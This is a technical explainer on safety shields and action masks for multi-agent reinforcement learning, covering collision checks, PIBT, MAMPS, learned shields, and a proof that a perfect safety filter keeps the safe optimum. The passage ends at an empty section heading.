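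Adding a "stay" action would help, but not always. A boat that chooses earlier doesn't check its claim against the current position of a boat that has yet to choose, so it may claim a place too close for the other boat to stay where it is. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) describes a similar problem for robots in general. A safety filter easily handles the single collision constraint between two robots, but when more robots are nearby, satisfying one pair's constraint can conflict with a constraint involving a third robot.

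Like other checks that cover only the ends of moves, this one can miss a collision on the way. Suppose two boats are 580 metres apart and each moves to the other's position. After the step they are again 580 metres apart, well over the 300-metre limit, but they have met head-on halfway. A simulator that looks only at end positions would not record the collision.

A better check uses the whole path. Let **r** be the position of one boat relative to the other at the start, and **m** the change in that relative position over the step. If both boats travel in straight lines at constant speed, their distance after a fraction t of the step is |**r** + t**m**|. It is smallest at

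t* = −(**r** · **m**) / |**m**|²,

or at the start or end of the step if t* falls outside the range from 0 to 1. In the swap, **r** is 580 metres and **m** is −1,160 metres along the same line, so t* = ½ and the smallest distance is zero. Wind and current could upset this timing on a real lake. A more cautious check would keep the two tracks at least 300 metres apart along their whole length, at the price of forbidding more moves.

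### What the boat experiments measured

Yanes Luis and colleagues trained fleets of one, two and three boats for 10,000 simulated missions each. A mission had 50 steps, or 29 kilometres per boat. The simulated pollution either varied smoothly across the lake or formed algae blooms with sharp edges.

They then compared the trained fleets with three other planners on up to 300 new missions for each kind of pollution. The "lawnmower" travels in parallel lines. The random wanderer goes straight until it meets an obstacle, then picks a new direction. In the particle swarm, each boat steers towards places with high pollution or high uncertainty. The table gives the final pollution map's error, calculated as the sum of absolute errors divided by the total pollution.

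| Planner | Smooth pollution: 1, 2, 3 boats | Algae blooms: 1, 2, 3 boats |
|---|---|---|
| Trained fleet | 0.44, 0.34, 0.24 | 0.20, 0.07, 0.04 |
| Particle swarm | 0.40, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.38, 0.38, 0.35 |
| Lawnmower | 0.63, 0.54, 0.41 | 0.30, 0.14, 0.10 |
| Random wanderer | 0.66, 0.47, 0.39 | 0.36, 0.16, 0.09 |

The trained fleet was clearly ahead with three boats, but the particle swarm did slightly better with one boat and smooth pollution. Each added boat reduced the trained fleet's error, so any performance lost to SafeConsensus did not cancel the benefit of a larger fleet.

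The paper does not measure the loss in optimality from the consensus step. It reports no run without that step, and none that replaces the greedy order with a search over joint actions. Comparing the trained fleet with the other planners does not isolate the loss, because they choose every move differently, and the particle swarm also builds its pollution map with a different statistical model.

### Stopping and making way

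Researchers in multi-agent pathfinding have measured the effect of the rule for resolving conflicts by running the same trained policy under two rules. The older rule comes from *Graph Neural Networks for Decentralized Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2019). If a robot's chosen move would hit an obstacle or another robot, the robot stays where it is, and if two robots would swap cells, both stay.

This rule prevents collisions but easily causes deadlocks. At the crossing, both robots choose "forward" and the rule stops both. Their state is unchanged, so if their policies are deterministic, they choose "forward" again, and the team loses two points per step forever. A stopped robot also forces any robot that was about to enter its cell to stop. Robots that choose their moves at random can eventually break the deadlock at the crossing, but in a crowd, many robots may have to pick the right moves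 by chance at the same time.

Veerapaneni, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Learnt Local MAPF Policies with Heuristic Search*, replaced this "naive" rule with a planning algorithm called Priority Inheritance with Backtracking, or PIBT. Each robot supplies a ranking of all five of its actions (four directions and waiting) instead of a single choice. The robots then choose in order of priority:

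1. A robot tries its favourite action. It skips the action if the target cell is an obstacle, if a robot that has already chosen has reserved the cell, or if the move would swap places with such a robot.
2. If the cell is free, the robot reserves it. If a robot that has not chosen yet is standing there, that robot must choose next. It inherits the first robot's priority and has to find somewhere else to go.
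3. If it finds a place, both moves stand. If it can't, the first robot gives up the cell and tries the next action in its ranking.

Suppose that robot A needs to go east along a corridor and robot B is resting at its goal in the next cell. Under the naive rule, A waits for as long as B rests. Under PIBT, A reserves B's cell, so B has to look for another. B can't go west, because the two robots would swap places. If a cell to the side is free, B steps into it and can return to its goal once A has passed. If B has no way out, A tries another action.

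PIBT always finds a collision-free set of moves on a grid, because in the worst case all the robots can wait. It also checks for swaps, in which two robots trade places. SafeConsensus has no such fallback and, unlike PIBT, can't go back to revise an earlier agent's choice.

Veerapaneni and colleagues give robots far from their goals a high initial priority and reduce a robot's priority to zero when it arrives. They tested two learned policies on a 32 × 32 grid with 10% obstacles: MAGAT, an existing neural network in which nearby robots exchange messages, and a much smaller network without messages. The table shows how often all the robots reached their goals. In the last column, the robots use no learned policy and rank their actions by the exact distance left to the goal.

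| Robots | MAGAT, naive rule | MAGAT, PIBT | Small network, PIBT | Exact distances, PIBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 100% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 42% | 97% | 88% | 98% |
| 200 | 0% | 59% | 59% | 83% |
| 300 | not reported | 0% | 0% | 55% |

With 100 robots, replacing the naive rule with PIBT raised MAGAT's success from 42% to 97% without retraining. The small network failed completely with 50 robots under the naive rule. Veerapaneni and colleagues saw that under this rule only the robots at the edge of a crowd could move at first, while those inside took longer to get out. PIBT also let robots get past others that were resting on their goals. Such blockages caused most of the naive rule's failures in small fleets. The extra computation took about 3% of MAGAT's running time with 200 robots.

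Every run in this comparison had some protection against collisions, so the table shows the difference between two safety rules, not how much performance is lost by adding one. Still, the difference is large enough that we can infer little about a policy from a poor result under a naive rule.

Sorting a robot's actions from most to least probable worked much worse than drawing the ranking at random, one action after another, with chances proportional to the policy's probabilities. With sorting, pairs of robots often moved back and forth between the same few positions. If other robots have already ruled out some of a robot's actions, the first permitted action in its random ranking has the same distribution as an action drawn from the policy's probabilities after masking and rescaling.

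With 200 robots, PIBT did better with exact distances (last column of the table) than with either network. In sparser traffic, with 50 robots, MAGAT found shorter paths, averaging 23.5 steps per robot against 25.9 with exact distances. Exact distances are easy to compute on a known grid but may not be available elsewhere. When Veerapaneni and colleagues added errors of up to 10% to the distances, PIBT without learning failed entirely.

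*Work Smarter Not Harder* (Veerapaneni, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on 27 benchmark maps with more than 3,000 test scenarios, using networks trained to imitate a strong central planner. Under the naive rule, the networks did badly on most maps even after training on more than 700,000 examples, but under PIBT they beat a leading learned method after four minutes of training. Their paths were still longer than those of PIBT with exact distances, although the planner they imitated finds shorter ones. A network that ranks moves only by how close they are to the goal reproduces plain PIBT, so the paper recommends plain PIBT as a baseline for any policy that uses this shield.

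No rule for a single step can easily resolve the remaining failures. Most often, a robot resting on its goal blocked the way for another, and the stuck robots jittered back and forth. Veerapaneni and colleagues suggest that the first robot's mistake was entering its goal too soon. In other cases, crowds of robots jammed at bottlenecks.

PIBT shielding has since become common. *Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) uses it as its main method and cites several other studies that do. *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) tested policies with and without it and found that some gained much more from it than others, so the shield can change which method appears best. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) speeds up PIBT shielding by handling separate groups of conflicting robots in parallel, but in dense crowds the robots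 can form one large group, and shielding then becomes a major part of the running time.

Waiting is no longer a safe fallback when robots cannot stop immediately. *GAMBIT* (2026) therefore extends PIBT's collision check to the robots' braking paths. It also lowers the reward during training whenever the shield overrides a robot's choice.

### Giving way on a motorway

*Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic* (Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues, 2021) also applies its safety step during training, and includes a policy without it in the comparison. Automated cars on a motorway and its entry ramp share the road with simulated human drivers. Every 0.2 seconds, each automated car chooses to change lane to the left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on. A mask removes only the obviously invalid actions, such as changing to a lane that doesn't exist.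 A "safety supervisor" overrides the cars' choices to prevent collisions.

The supervisor deals with the cars in order of urgency. Leaving out a small random term that breaks ties, a car's priority is

p = p_m + p_d + p_h.

The first term, p_m, is 0.5 on the merging lane and 0 elsewhere. The second, p_d, is the fraction of the merging lane that the car has covered, and is also 0 elsewhere. The third is p_h = −log(d / 1.2v), where d is the distance to the car ahead in metres and v is the speed in metres per second, so it rises as the gap shrinks. A car that has covered 80 of the merging lane's 100 metres, travelling at 25 metres per second with a gap of 30 metres, has a priority of 0.5 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.3. A car on the motorway at the same speed with a gap of 15 metres has a priority of 0.69, so the merging car goes first. This order is meant to prevent deadlocks at the end of the ramp, and the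 reward also penalises waiting there.

For each car in turn, the supervisor predicts the paths of the car and its neighbours over several steps. It uses standard driver models for human drivers, the approved actions of automated cars it has already checked, and the previous actions of those it has not yet checked. If two paths come too close, it replaces the car's action with the valid one that keeps the largest safety margin.

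This replacement can reduce speed. If speeding up is unsafe but carrying on and slowing down are both safe, the supervisor may pick slowing down because it leaves a larger gap, even if the policy rates carrying on much higher. SafeConsensus would keep the highest-rated safe action. When no action is safe, the supervisor takes the least dangerous one, which keeps the system running but does not guarantee safety.

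Chen and colleagues tested the trained policies in 30 runs with each of three random seeds. Medium traffic had four to eight vehicles and hard traffic had seven to eleven. The table gives collision rates and average speeds in metres per second.

| Supervisor | Medium traffic | Hard traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7%, 20.3 | 16%, 21.7 |
| Looks 3 steps ahead | 3%, 24.2 | 14%, 22.5 |
| Looks 8 steps ahead | 0%, 24.1 | 0%, 22.7 |
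| Looks 14 steps ahead | 1%, 24.1 | 5%, 21.8 |

The supervisor prevented every collision in the tests when it looked eight steps ahead, and the cars also drove faster than without it. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to training. A collision ends a run, so cars that crash often early on get less experience. The supervisor prevents most of those early crashes. It took 28 milliseconds per decision in hard traffic, within the 200 available.

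Zero collisions in 90 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. The speeds show that the supervisor helped this algorithm learn, but they don't rule out a loss in optimality. The policy learned without the supervisor was neither safe nor the best possible, so we don't know how far the supervised cars were from the safe optimum, and the same is true for the boats.

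## Looking further ahead than the next step

The motorway supervisor prevented more collisions with a lookahead of eight steps than with three. Any vehicle that can't stop immediately needs this kind of lookahead.

Suppose two robots are 5 metres apart in a one-lane corridor, approaching each other head-on at 2 metres per second each. They choose an action once a second, can brake at 1 m/s², and can neither swerve nor reverse. If both keep their speed for another second, they end up 1 metre apart. A mask that checks only the next step permits this because they don't collide during that second. But a robot moving at speed v with braking power b needs v²/(2b) to stop, which is 2 metres here, so the pair needs 4 metres. Even if both then brake fully, they collide about a quarter of a second later, at a closing speed of about 3.5 metres per second.

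At 5 metres, both robots have to brake at once. Each then travels 1.5 metres in the next second and slows to 1 metre per second, and they come to rest 1 metre apart. In general, a joint action is safe if the gap it leaves is larger than the two stopping distances together, (v_A² + v_B²)/2b. For two robots at 2 metres per second that can brake or carry on, this gives:

| Gap now | Safe joint actions |
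|---|---|
| More than 8 m | All four |
| More than 6 m, up to 8 m | Any in which at least one robot brakes |
| More than 4 m, up to 6 m | Both brake |
| 4 m or less | None |

In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis use "deadlock state" to mean a state with no safe action. This differs from the deadlock at the crossing, where the robots can stay safe forever but make no progress.

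### Computing the safe set

The safe set contains the states from which some choice of actions avoids collisions for ever. In a straight corridor the stopping distances are enough to find it. In general, an algorithm finds it by deletion. It starts with all collision-free states, W₀, and repeats one operation:

W_(k+1) = the states in W_k from which some joint action keeps every possible next state in W_k.

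Each round deletes the states from which every joint action may lead to a collision or to an already deleted state. When a round deletes nothing, the remaining states, W, are the safe set.

As an example, two robots move along a corridor divided into cells, with zero to eight free cells between them. Each robot has a speed of 0, 1 or 2 cells per step, so there are 9 × 3 × 3 = 81 states. In each step, the robots move at their current speeds and then change speed by at most one. A robot at speed 2 therefore covers at least 2 + 1 = 3 more cells before it stops.

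The first round deletes 18 states in which the robots are about to cover more cells than lie between them. The second round deletes six more. For example, if both robots have speed 2 and there are four free cells between them, they cover all four in the next step and are still moving. The third round deletes nothing, so 57 states remain.

| Speeds | Free cells: deleted in round 1 | Deleted in round 2 | Safe |
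|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | – | – | 0 or more |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | – | 1 or more |
| 1 and 1 | 0–1 | – | 2 or more |
| 2 and 0 | 0–1 | 2 | 3 or more |
| 2 and 1 | 0–2 | 3 | 4 or more |
| 2 and 2 | 0–3 | 4–5 | 6 or more |

In a safe state, the most permissive safe mask permits a joint action exactly when every possible next state is also in the safe set. Suppose both robots have speed 1 and there are seven free cells between them. Each can slow down, hold its speed or speed up, so there are nine joint actions. Whichever they choose, five free cells remain after the move. That gap is safe for every combination of speeds except 2 and 2, so the mask removes only the joint action in which both speed up. If they start with five free cells, three remain after the move, and one robot may speed up only if the other slows to a stop.

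This mask is unique and permits every action that any safe mask permits (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024, *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*). Oh and colleagues' optimality result applies to this kind of mask. The mask also works on joint actions, and splitting such a mask into independent masks for each agent can remove the best safe joint action, as Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) show in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

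The safe set still includes states in which the robots block each other permanently. A designer can also remove states from this set if the goal can't be reached from them. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone that must not drain its battery before it arrives. Such a shield keeps the goal reachable, but the drone is guaranteed to get there only under further assumptions, such as that it keeps exploring.

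### From a written rule to a shield

A safety rule can also depend on the past. Alshiekh and colleagues write their rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank. The agent opens and closes a valve that lets in 1 to 2 litres per second when open, while 0 to 1 litres per second flow out. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Part of the rule is

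G(level < 100) ∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

This means that the level always stays below 100 litres, and that once the valve closes it stays closed for the next two seconds as well. The shield is then built as follows:

1. A program translates the rule into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that keeps track of the relevant past, such as how long ago the valve switched.
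2. The designer supplies a second automaton, a coarse model of everything the tank might do.
3. The program combines the two into a game. In each turn the environment chooses what happens to the water level and the agent chooses a valve setting. The environment wins if it can break the rule.
4. The program deletes the positions from which the environment can force a win, by the same method as in the corridor. The remaining positions form the "winning region", which is the safe set for this rule.
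5. The shield permits only actions that lead to a position in the winning region.

The game for the tank has 602 positions. The finished shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because an opened valve has to stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres. When the tank runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres if the valve closed.

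The agent has to see the state of the shield as well as the water level. At 50 litres, the shield may permit or forbid closing the valve, depending on when the valve last switched. An agent that sees only the level can't tell these cases apart. Alshiekh and colleagues' argument that learning still converges therefore assumes that the agent sees both.

The designer doesn't have to know the rewards or the exact probabilities of events. But any behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the agent in the game, so the shield doesn't guarantee safety if the tank springs a leak that the model doesn't include. The software also has to identify the current model state. The toolkit in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* needs a function that translates the agent's observations into model states.

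Treating the environment as an opponent can make a shield very cautious. Könighofer and colleagues describe a drone flying near a building while a south-westerly wind may push it diagonally. In a cell beside the building, flying north or east could end in a crash, so the algorithm deletes the cell. Two more rounds delete cells from which the wind could force a crash in two or three moves, however unlikely that sequence of gusts is.

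Their alternative permits an action if the drone's probability of crashing within h steps is at most ε, assuming it flies as safely as possible after that action. In one test, the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone at each move, and h was 20. With ε = 0, the drone learned to take a long way round the building. With ε = 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings. It also learned faster and collected more reward than with ε = 0 or no shield, but it sometimes crashed during training.

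The threshold does not limit the risk of a whole flight. Suppose a shortcut carries a 10% risk of a crash at each of four steps, a safe action is always available, and the threshold ε is 0.1. The shield permits the shortcut each time because the drone could fly safely afterwards. A drone that takes it all four times has a 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, chance of crashing.

### One shield for the team, or one for each region

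*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) applies this construction to a team by treating all its agents as one player who chooses joint actions. In its small example, a blue and an orange robot move along a row of six cells. The model includes only the signed distance between them, which has 11 possible values, instead of all 36 pairs of positions. The rule forbids a distance of zero. It also forbids neighbouring robots from swapping cells, and neither may move into the other's cell if the other stays there, but one may follow the other.

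The central shield overrides actions that would cause a collision. If the blue robot stays in cell 3 and the orange robot tries to move there from cell 4, the shield makes the orange robot stay where it is and subtracts a small amount from its reward. When the shield corrects a joint action, it changes the actions of as few robots as possible.

The obstacle is size. On a grid of 100 cells with five actions per robot, n robots have 100ⁿ combinations of positions and 5ⁿ joint actions:

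| Robots | Joint states | Joint actions | Pairs of state and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 25 | 250,000 |
| 3 | 1 million | 125 | 125 million |
| 4 | 100 million | 625 | 62.5 billion |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | about 10 million | about 10²⁷ |

Momentum makes this worse, because three possible speeds per robot multiply the number of states by 3ⁿ for n robots, or 81 for four. The deletion algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the game, which grows exponentially with the number of robots. According to Könighofer and colleagues, current methods can handle billions of states. On this grid, that is enough for four robots without momentum, but not five. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two robots on their grid maps.

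They therefore also divide the map into regions, each with its own shield. They call this "factored shielding", although a regional shield still selects among joint actions instead of giving each agent a separate mask. Each shield covers whichever robots are in its region, up to a fixed number. In a block of 3 × 3 cells, each robot has ten possible positions, counting "outside" as one. Four robots then have 10,000 joint states per block, instead of 100 million on the whole map.

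A robot needs the approval of both shields to cross the border between their regions. Suppose one shield covers cells 1 to 3 of the row and another covers cells 4 to 6, and orange tries to move from cell 4 to cell 3. If blue is in cell 3, the shield there rejects the move and orange stays where it is. The shield for cells 4 to 6 must allow for the chance that orange will be refused, so it can't let another robot enter cell 4 until orange has left. This prevents robots from following one another closely across a border. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues found that delays at borders sometimes made the learned policies worse than under a central shield, though neither kind of shield allowed any collisions in their tests.

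The design relies on "stay" as a safe default, but a vehicle that needs several metres to stop must know before it reaches the border whether it may cross. The saving also depends on traffic, since a region that has to admit every robot at once needs a shield nearly as complex as a central one. Brorholt and colleagues describe another variant in which the shields of nearby agents merge as needed. These shields look only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they don't guarantee safety beyond that.

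### Simulating an emergency stop

To permit one action safely, a robot doesn't need a list of all safe states. It only has to know that the action leaves a way out. Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019), in *MAMPS*, check this by simulation while the robots are moving. MAMPS stands for multi-agent model predictive shielding. In the version they test, the way out is for every robot to brake as hard as it can and then stay at rest. At each step, the algorithm works as follows:

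1. It simulates one step in which every robot takes the action chosen by its learned policy.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates all the robots braking until they stand still.
3. If nobody collides, the robots carry out their actions. Otherwise, each robot that collided in the simulation has to brake now, and the algorithm tests the new combination of actions.
4. If a test fails without adding any robot to those that have to brake, all the robots brake.

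The repetition is necessary because one robot's braking can endanger another. In an example with three robots, the middle one is heading for an obstacle. If it brakes, the robot on its right will hit it, so that robot has to brake too. The robot on the left can continue, but a simpler shield that treats the team as a single system would stop all three.

The safety proof is by induction. Suppose the robots can all stop safely from their current state. If they brake for one step, they can still stop safely from the next state, so braking is always available as a last resort. The algorithm permits any other joint action only if the robots could still stop safely after it. Robots that start at rest without touching therefore never collide.

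MAMPS needs little computation because it never lists the joint states. A team of N robots needs at most about N + 1 rounds of simulation per step. But it forbids some safe actions. In the corridor with a gap of 7 metres, only one robot needs to brake. If both learned policies choose to carry on, though, the simulation shows both robots in a collision, so MAMPS makes both brake. Zhang and colleagues accept this loss because finding the largest group of robots that can keep their learned actions could mean checking 2^N combinations. Because braking is its only backup, MAMPS also forbids actions after which a robot could avoid a collision by steering but not by stopping.

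Zhang and colleagues tested MAMPS in simulation with three or four robots and three or four obstacles, using 500 runs per setting. The robots had trained with a collision penalty but no shield. With four robots, four obstacles and no shield, a robot avoided collisions in less than half of its runs. With either MAMPS or the simpler shield, no robot collided. Robots reached their goals far more often with MAMPS than with the simpler shield, in many cases about ten times as often. With three robots, MAMPS robots did nearly as well as robots without a shield, but with four they did much worse. Zhang and colleagues think the robots made more emergency stops because they encountered each other more often.

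These figures don't measure the distance to the safe optimum. Unshielded robots could collide and still count as having reached their goals, which makes the shielded robots look worse. The policies were also trained without the shield, so they had no chance to learn routes that avoid triggering it.

MAMPS needs the positions and speeds of all the robots and an exact, deterministic model of how they move. The guarantee also requires a starting state from which the robots can stop. If a person steps out in front of a robot that is moving too fast to stop, the team is in a deadlock state and the guarantee no longer holds. The algorithm as printed would then run forever, because it returns an action only after a simulation without a collision, so a working version has to brake even when no simulation avoids one.

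### Learning the mask from accidents

Without a model, agents can learn from experience which actions to forbid, but they have to make some mistakes first. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes an algorithm for this called ShieldPPO. Whenever an agent takes a catastrophic action, ShieldPPO records the state and action in a table and never permits that pair again. Agents can share the table, so each avoids the others' mistakes.

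They tested this on a grid where some tiles might be lava. An agent lost 1,000 points for stepping on lava and gained 10 for reaching the goal. Without a shield, agents trained with PPO mostly learned not to move. Ten agents that shared a table found the best policy about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables, and made fewer mistakes as a group. But each agent moved in its own copy of the grid, so they never had to avoid one another. In a shared space, the state includes the positions of the other robots. With four robots on 100 cells, the same state would rarely recur, so a table of exact states would offer little protection.

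The harder problem is to find the action that caused an accident. Shperberg and colleagues describe a chain of states in which every action leads to the next state and the last state is a disaster. The mistake was the action that led into the chain. In the corridor, the robots collide while they are braking, so a table that records the last action as the cause would forbid braking, although the mistake was to carry on at 5 metres. ShieldPPO avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can find out which action was at fault, for example from a simulator that can run backwards or an expert who investigates the accident.

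A learner could in principle work backwards by itself, as the deletion algorithm does. Once it had recorded every action in a state as catastrophic, it would also forbid any action that leads to that state. But each deletion would require several accidents. In the grid corridor, two robots at speed 2 have four joint actions, so the learner would need four collisions to find out that a single state has no safe action.

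Melcer and colleagues replace the table with neural networks, which can generalise to states they haven't seen. Each agent i has a network that gives each of its actions a safety score Fᵢ between 0 and 1, and its mask permits the actions that score above 0.5. The agents know only which joint actions turned out to be unsafe, so the method combines their scores into an estimate for the joint action:

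F(s, a) = max(D(s, a), smallest Fᵢ(s, aᵢ)).

D is another network that takes the whole joint action as input. Training pushes F towards 1 for safe joint actions and towards 0 for unsafe ones. F is never lower than the smallest individual score, so in an unsafe joint action at least one agent's action must get a low score, and that agent's mask then blocks it. At the crossing, the networks might give B's "forward" a score of 0 and all other actions a score of 1, which rules out the collision. The joint action in which A waits and B goes is also safe, so D has to supply its F value of 1, but B's mask still blocks it.

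Each agent must also have at least one permitted action. The method therefore divides an agent's scores in each state by the highest score, so the best action always scores 1.

A mask that changes during training can destabilise the policy. In early experiments, some policies made their most likely action about 10²⁰⁰ times as likely as the next one. When the shield later blocked that action, the resulting update was large enough to cause numerical errors. Melcer and colleagues therefore stop PPO from raising an action's score once it is more than 20 above the lowest score, or lowering it once it is more than 20 below the highest. A difference of 20 still makes one action about half a billion times as likely as another.

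They tested the method on a grid where two agents had to reach their goals and in two small kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked. The agents had no model and received a signal only when they broke the safety rule. Unsafe actions per run fell to zero in all three settings, though only after collisions early in training. In the kitchens, the shielded agents earned almost as much reward as unshielded ones that kept colliding. On the grid, they earned more than the unshielded agents, which at first learned to collide immediately because a collision ended the run and so stopped the small penalty they received at each step.

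None of these settings involves momentum, and the method assumes that every state has a safe joint action. In a deadlock state, the training signal marks every joint action as unsafe. But each agent's best action always has a score of 1, so training cannot bring F below 1 when all the agents choose their best actions. The masks would let the robots continue, and the earlier move that made the collision unavoidable would still count as safe. As future work, Melcer and colleagues suggest training a separate network to predict deadlock states, so that the shield can treat any action leading to one as unsafe.

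## When the best safe policy survives censoring

A mask can forbid actions that are safe. MAMPS, for example, sometimes makes two robots brake when one would be enough. This lowers the best possible return only if the best safe plan needs one of the forbidden actions. A fleet can also fall short of the optimum for reasons unrelated to its mask. Write J*_mask for the highest return that any policy can reach while obeying the mask, and J_trained for the return that the fleet reaches after training. The total loss is then the sum of three gaps:

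J* − J_trained = (J* − J*_safe) + (J*_safe − J*_mask) + (J*_mask − J_trained)

Take the earlier mask that also forbids following at the crossing, and suppose that the trained robots average −6.5.

| Gap | Name used here | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| J* − J*_safe | Price of safety | −4 − (−5) = 1 |
| J*_safe − J*_mask | Price of caution | −5 − (−6) = 1 |
| J*_mask − J_trained | Learning gap | −6 − (−6.5) = 0.5 |

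Only the loss from caution comes from the mask. Agents without a mask also have a learning gap, but a mask can change its size by preventing useless crashes or, if the programmer applies it wrongly, by distorting what the agents learn.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) gives an example in which safety itself reduces performance. In a simulated task called Refuel, an agent has to reach a goal without running out of fuel, and its moves have uncertain results. The shield makes the agent turn back just before it strays too far from a recharging station. In very short runs, an unshielded agent often reaches the goal in under 13 steps by risking an empty tank, while the shielded agent never reaches it. The difference shrinks in longer runs because the shielded agent can keep trying until its moves turn out well.

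### A filter that forbids nothing safe

Oh and colleagues prove that the price of caution is zero for what they call a perfect filter. Let Ω be the safe set, and let A_safe(s) contain the actions that keep every possible next state in Ω. A filter φ replaces a proposed action a with an executed action φ(s, a). It is perfect if two things hold in every state of the safe set:

- φ(s, a) is in A_safe(s), whatever the agent proposes.
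- φ(s, a) = a if a is already in A_safe(s).

This filter is an override. The corresponding mask permits exactly the actions in A_safe(s), which makes it the most permissive safe mask.

Apart from technical conditions, the theorem assumes that

1. a perfect filter exists and does not change over time,
2. every run starts in the safe set,
3. the transition probabilities and the reward function do not change over time, and
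4. rewards are bounded, with a discount factor below 1.

It has three conclusions. The agent stays in the safe set throughout training, whichever algorithm it uses. Any algorithm proven to converge on ordinary Markov decision processes with bounded rewards also converges with the filter in place. A policy whose return is within ε of the best possible with the filter is also within ε of the safe optimum, as long as the same filter stays on after training.

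### Matching each policy to a safe one

The proof of the last conclusion compares the set of policies that choose only safe actions with the set that may choose any action and leave the filter to correct unsafe ones.

The first step is to show that a policy is safe exactly when it chooses only actions in A_safe. A policy that chooses only these actions never leaves Ω, so it never collides. If a policy sometimes takes another action in a state it can reach, it has some chance of leaving Ω. From outside Ω, no policy can avoid collisions with certainty. If one could, every state it might visit would be safe and therefore already in Ω. So the policy has some chance of colliding.

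Running any safe policy with the filter on changes none of its actions, so its return stays the same. The best return with the filter is therefore at least the safe optimum.

For the reverse, take any policy π and run it with the filter on. Define a new policy that chooses each safe action b as often as the filtered agent executes it:

π_exec(b | s) = Σ π(a | s), summed over all actions a with φ(s, a) = b.

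This policy chooses only safe actions and moves through the same states with the same probabilities as π does with the filter, so it has the same return. The best return with the filter is therefore at most the safe optimum, so the two are equal.

For example, suppose one controller steers both robots at the crossing. If it proposes "both go" in the first step, the filter replaces that joint action with "only A goes".

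| Joint action | Proposed by π | Chosen by π_exec |
|---|---|---|
| Both go | 0.3 | 0 |
| Only A goes | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Only B goes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neither goes | 0.1 | 0.1 |

An observer who sees only the robots' movements cannot tell the two policies apart.

If π is within ε of the best return achievable with the filter, then π_exec has the same return and is within ε of the safe optimum. The proof is even shorter with a mask instead of an override, because the policies that obey the most permissive safe mask are exactly the safe policies.

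The conclusion about convergence holds because the environment and a fixed filter together form another Markov decision process, with transition probabilities P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and rewards r(s, φ(s, a)). Neither changes over time, so existing convergence proofs apply if their other conditions hold, such as trying every action often enough. The theorem doesn't bound training time, and an override can make learning harder by giving different proposed actions the same effect.

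### Tests with a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning, using a small car with two separately driven wheels. In the "Goal" task, the car must drive to a fixed point without touching four pillars or the surrounding square wall. In the "Circle" task, it earns more reward the faster it drives along a circle, and it must stay inside a wall around the circle.

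A perfect filter is too hard to compute for a car with dozens of sensor readings, so the researchers trained two approximate ones. Both rely on a fallback policy trained to keep the car safe. The value-based filter uses a neural network's estimate of whether the car can still stay safe, and hands control to the fallback if the estimate is too low. The rollout-based filter works like MAMPS. It simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and permits the action only if the car comes to a stop without a violation.

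The car learned each task with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm. The first baseline was SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the run. The second was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which limits the expected cost of violations. Each method had five runs with different random seeds.

| | Rollout-based filter | Value-based filter | SAC, no filter | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
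| Violations, Goal | None | Some | More | Most |
| Violations, Circle | None | Some | Most | More |
| Final return, Goal | High | About the same | About the same | Lower at first, equal after longer training |
| Final return, Circle | Highest | Lower | Lower | Very low at first, then similar to SAC |

The value-based filter allowed some violations because its network was sometimes wrong, but it still had fewer than either baseline. The counts cover only training on the two tasks, which took 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle. They exclude the two million simulated steps already used to train the fallback policy.

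On the Circle task, the car with the rollout-based filter earned a higher return than the unfiltered car. The unfiltered car could have driven the same way, so its lower return must come from its learning gap. Oh and colleagues suggest that the reward for speed led the unfiltered car into the wall during exploration, while the filter kept the other car on productive paths.

These results are consistent with censoring causing no loss of optimality, but they don't measure that loss. The rollout-based filter is valid but not perfect, because it forbids any action from which its own fallback fails to stop the car, even if better driving could have saved it. Nobody computed the safe optimum for either task, so the baselines' larger learning gap could hide a small loss from censoring.

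The approach also works on more complex machines. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, trained a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints to walk while keeping its whole body out of a protected area. With a learned filter, the robot had a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the return it earned without the filter. They apply the theorem to an ideal version of their filter and note that it gives no guarantee for the learned one. The 3% loss in return could come from any of the three gaps.

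### When a safety margin closes a passage

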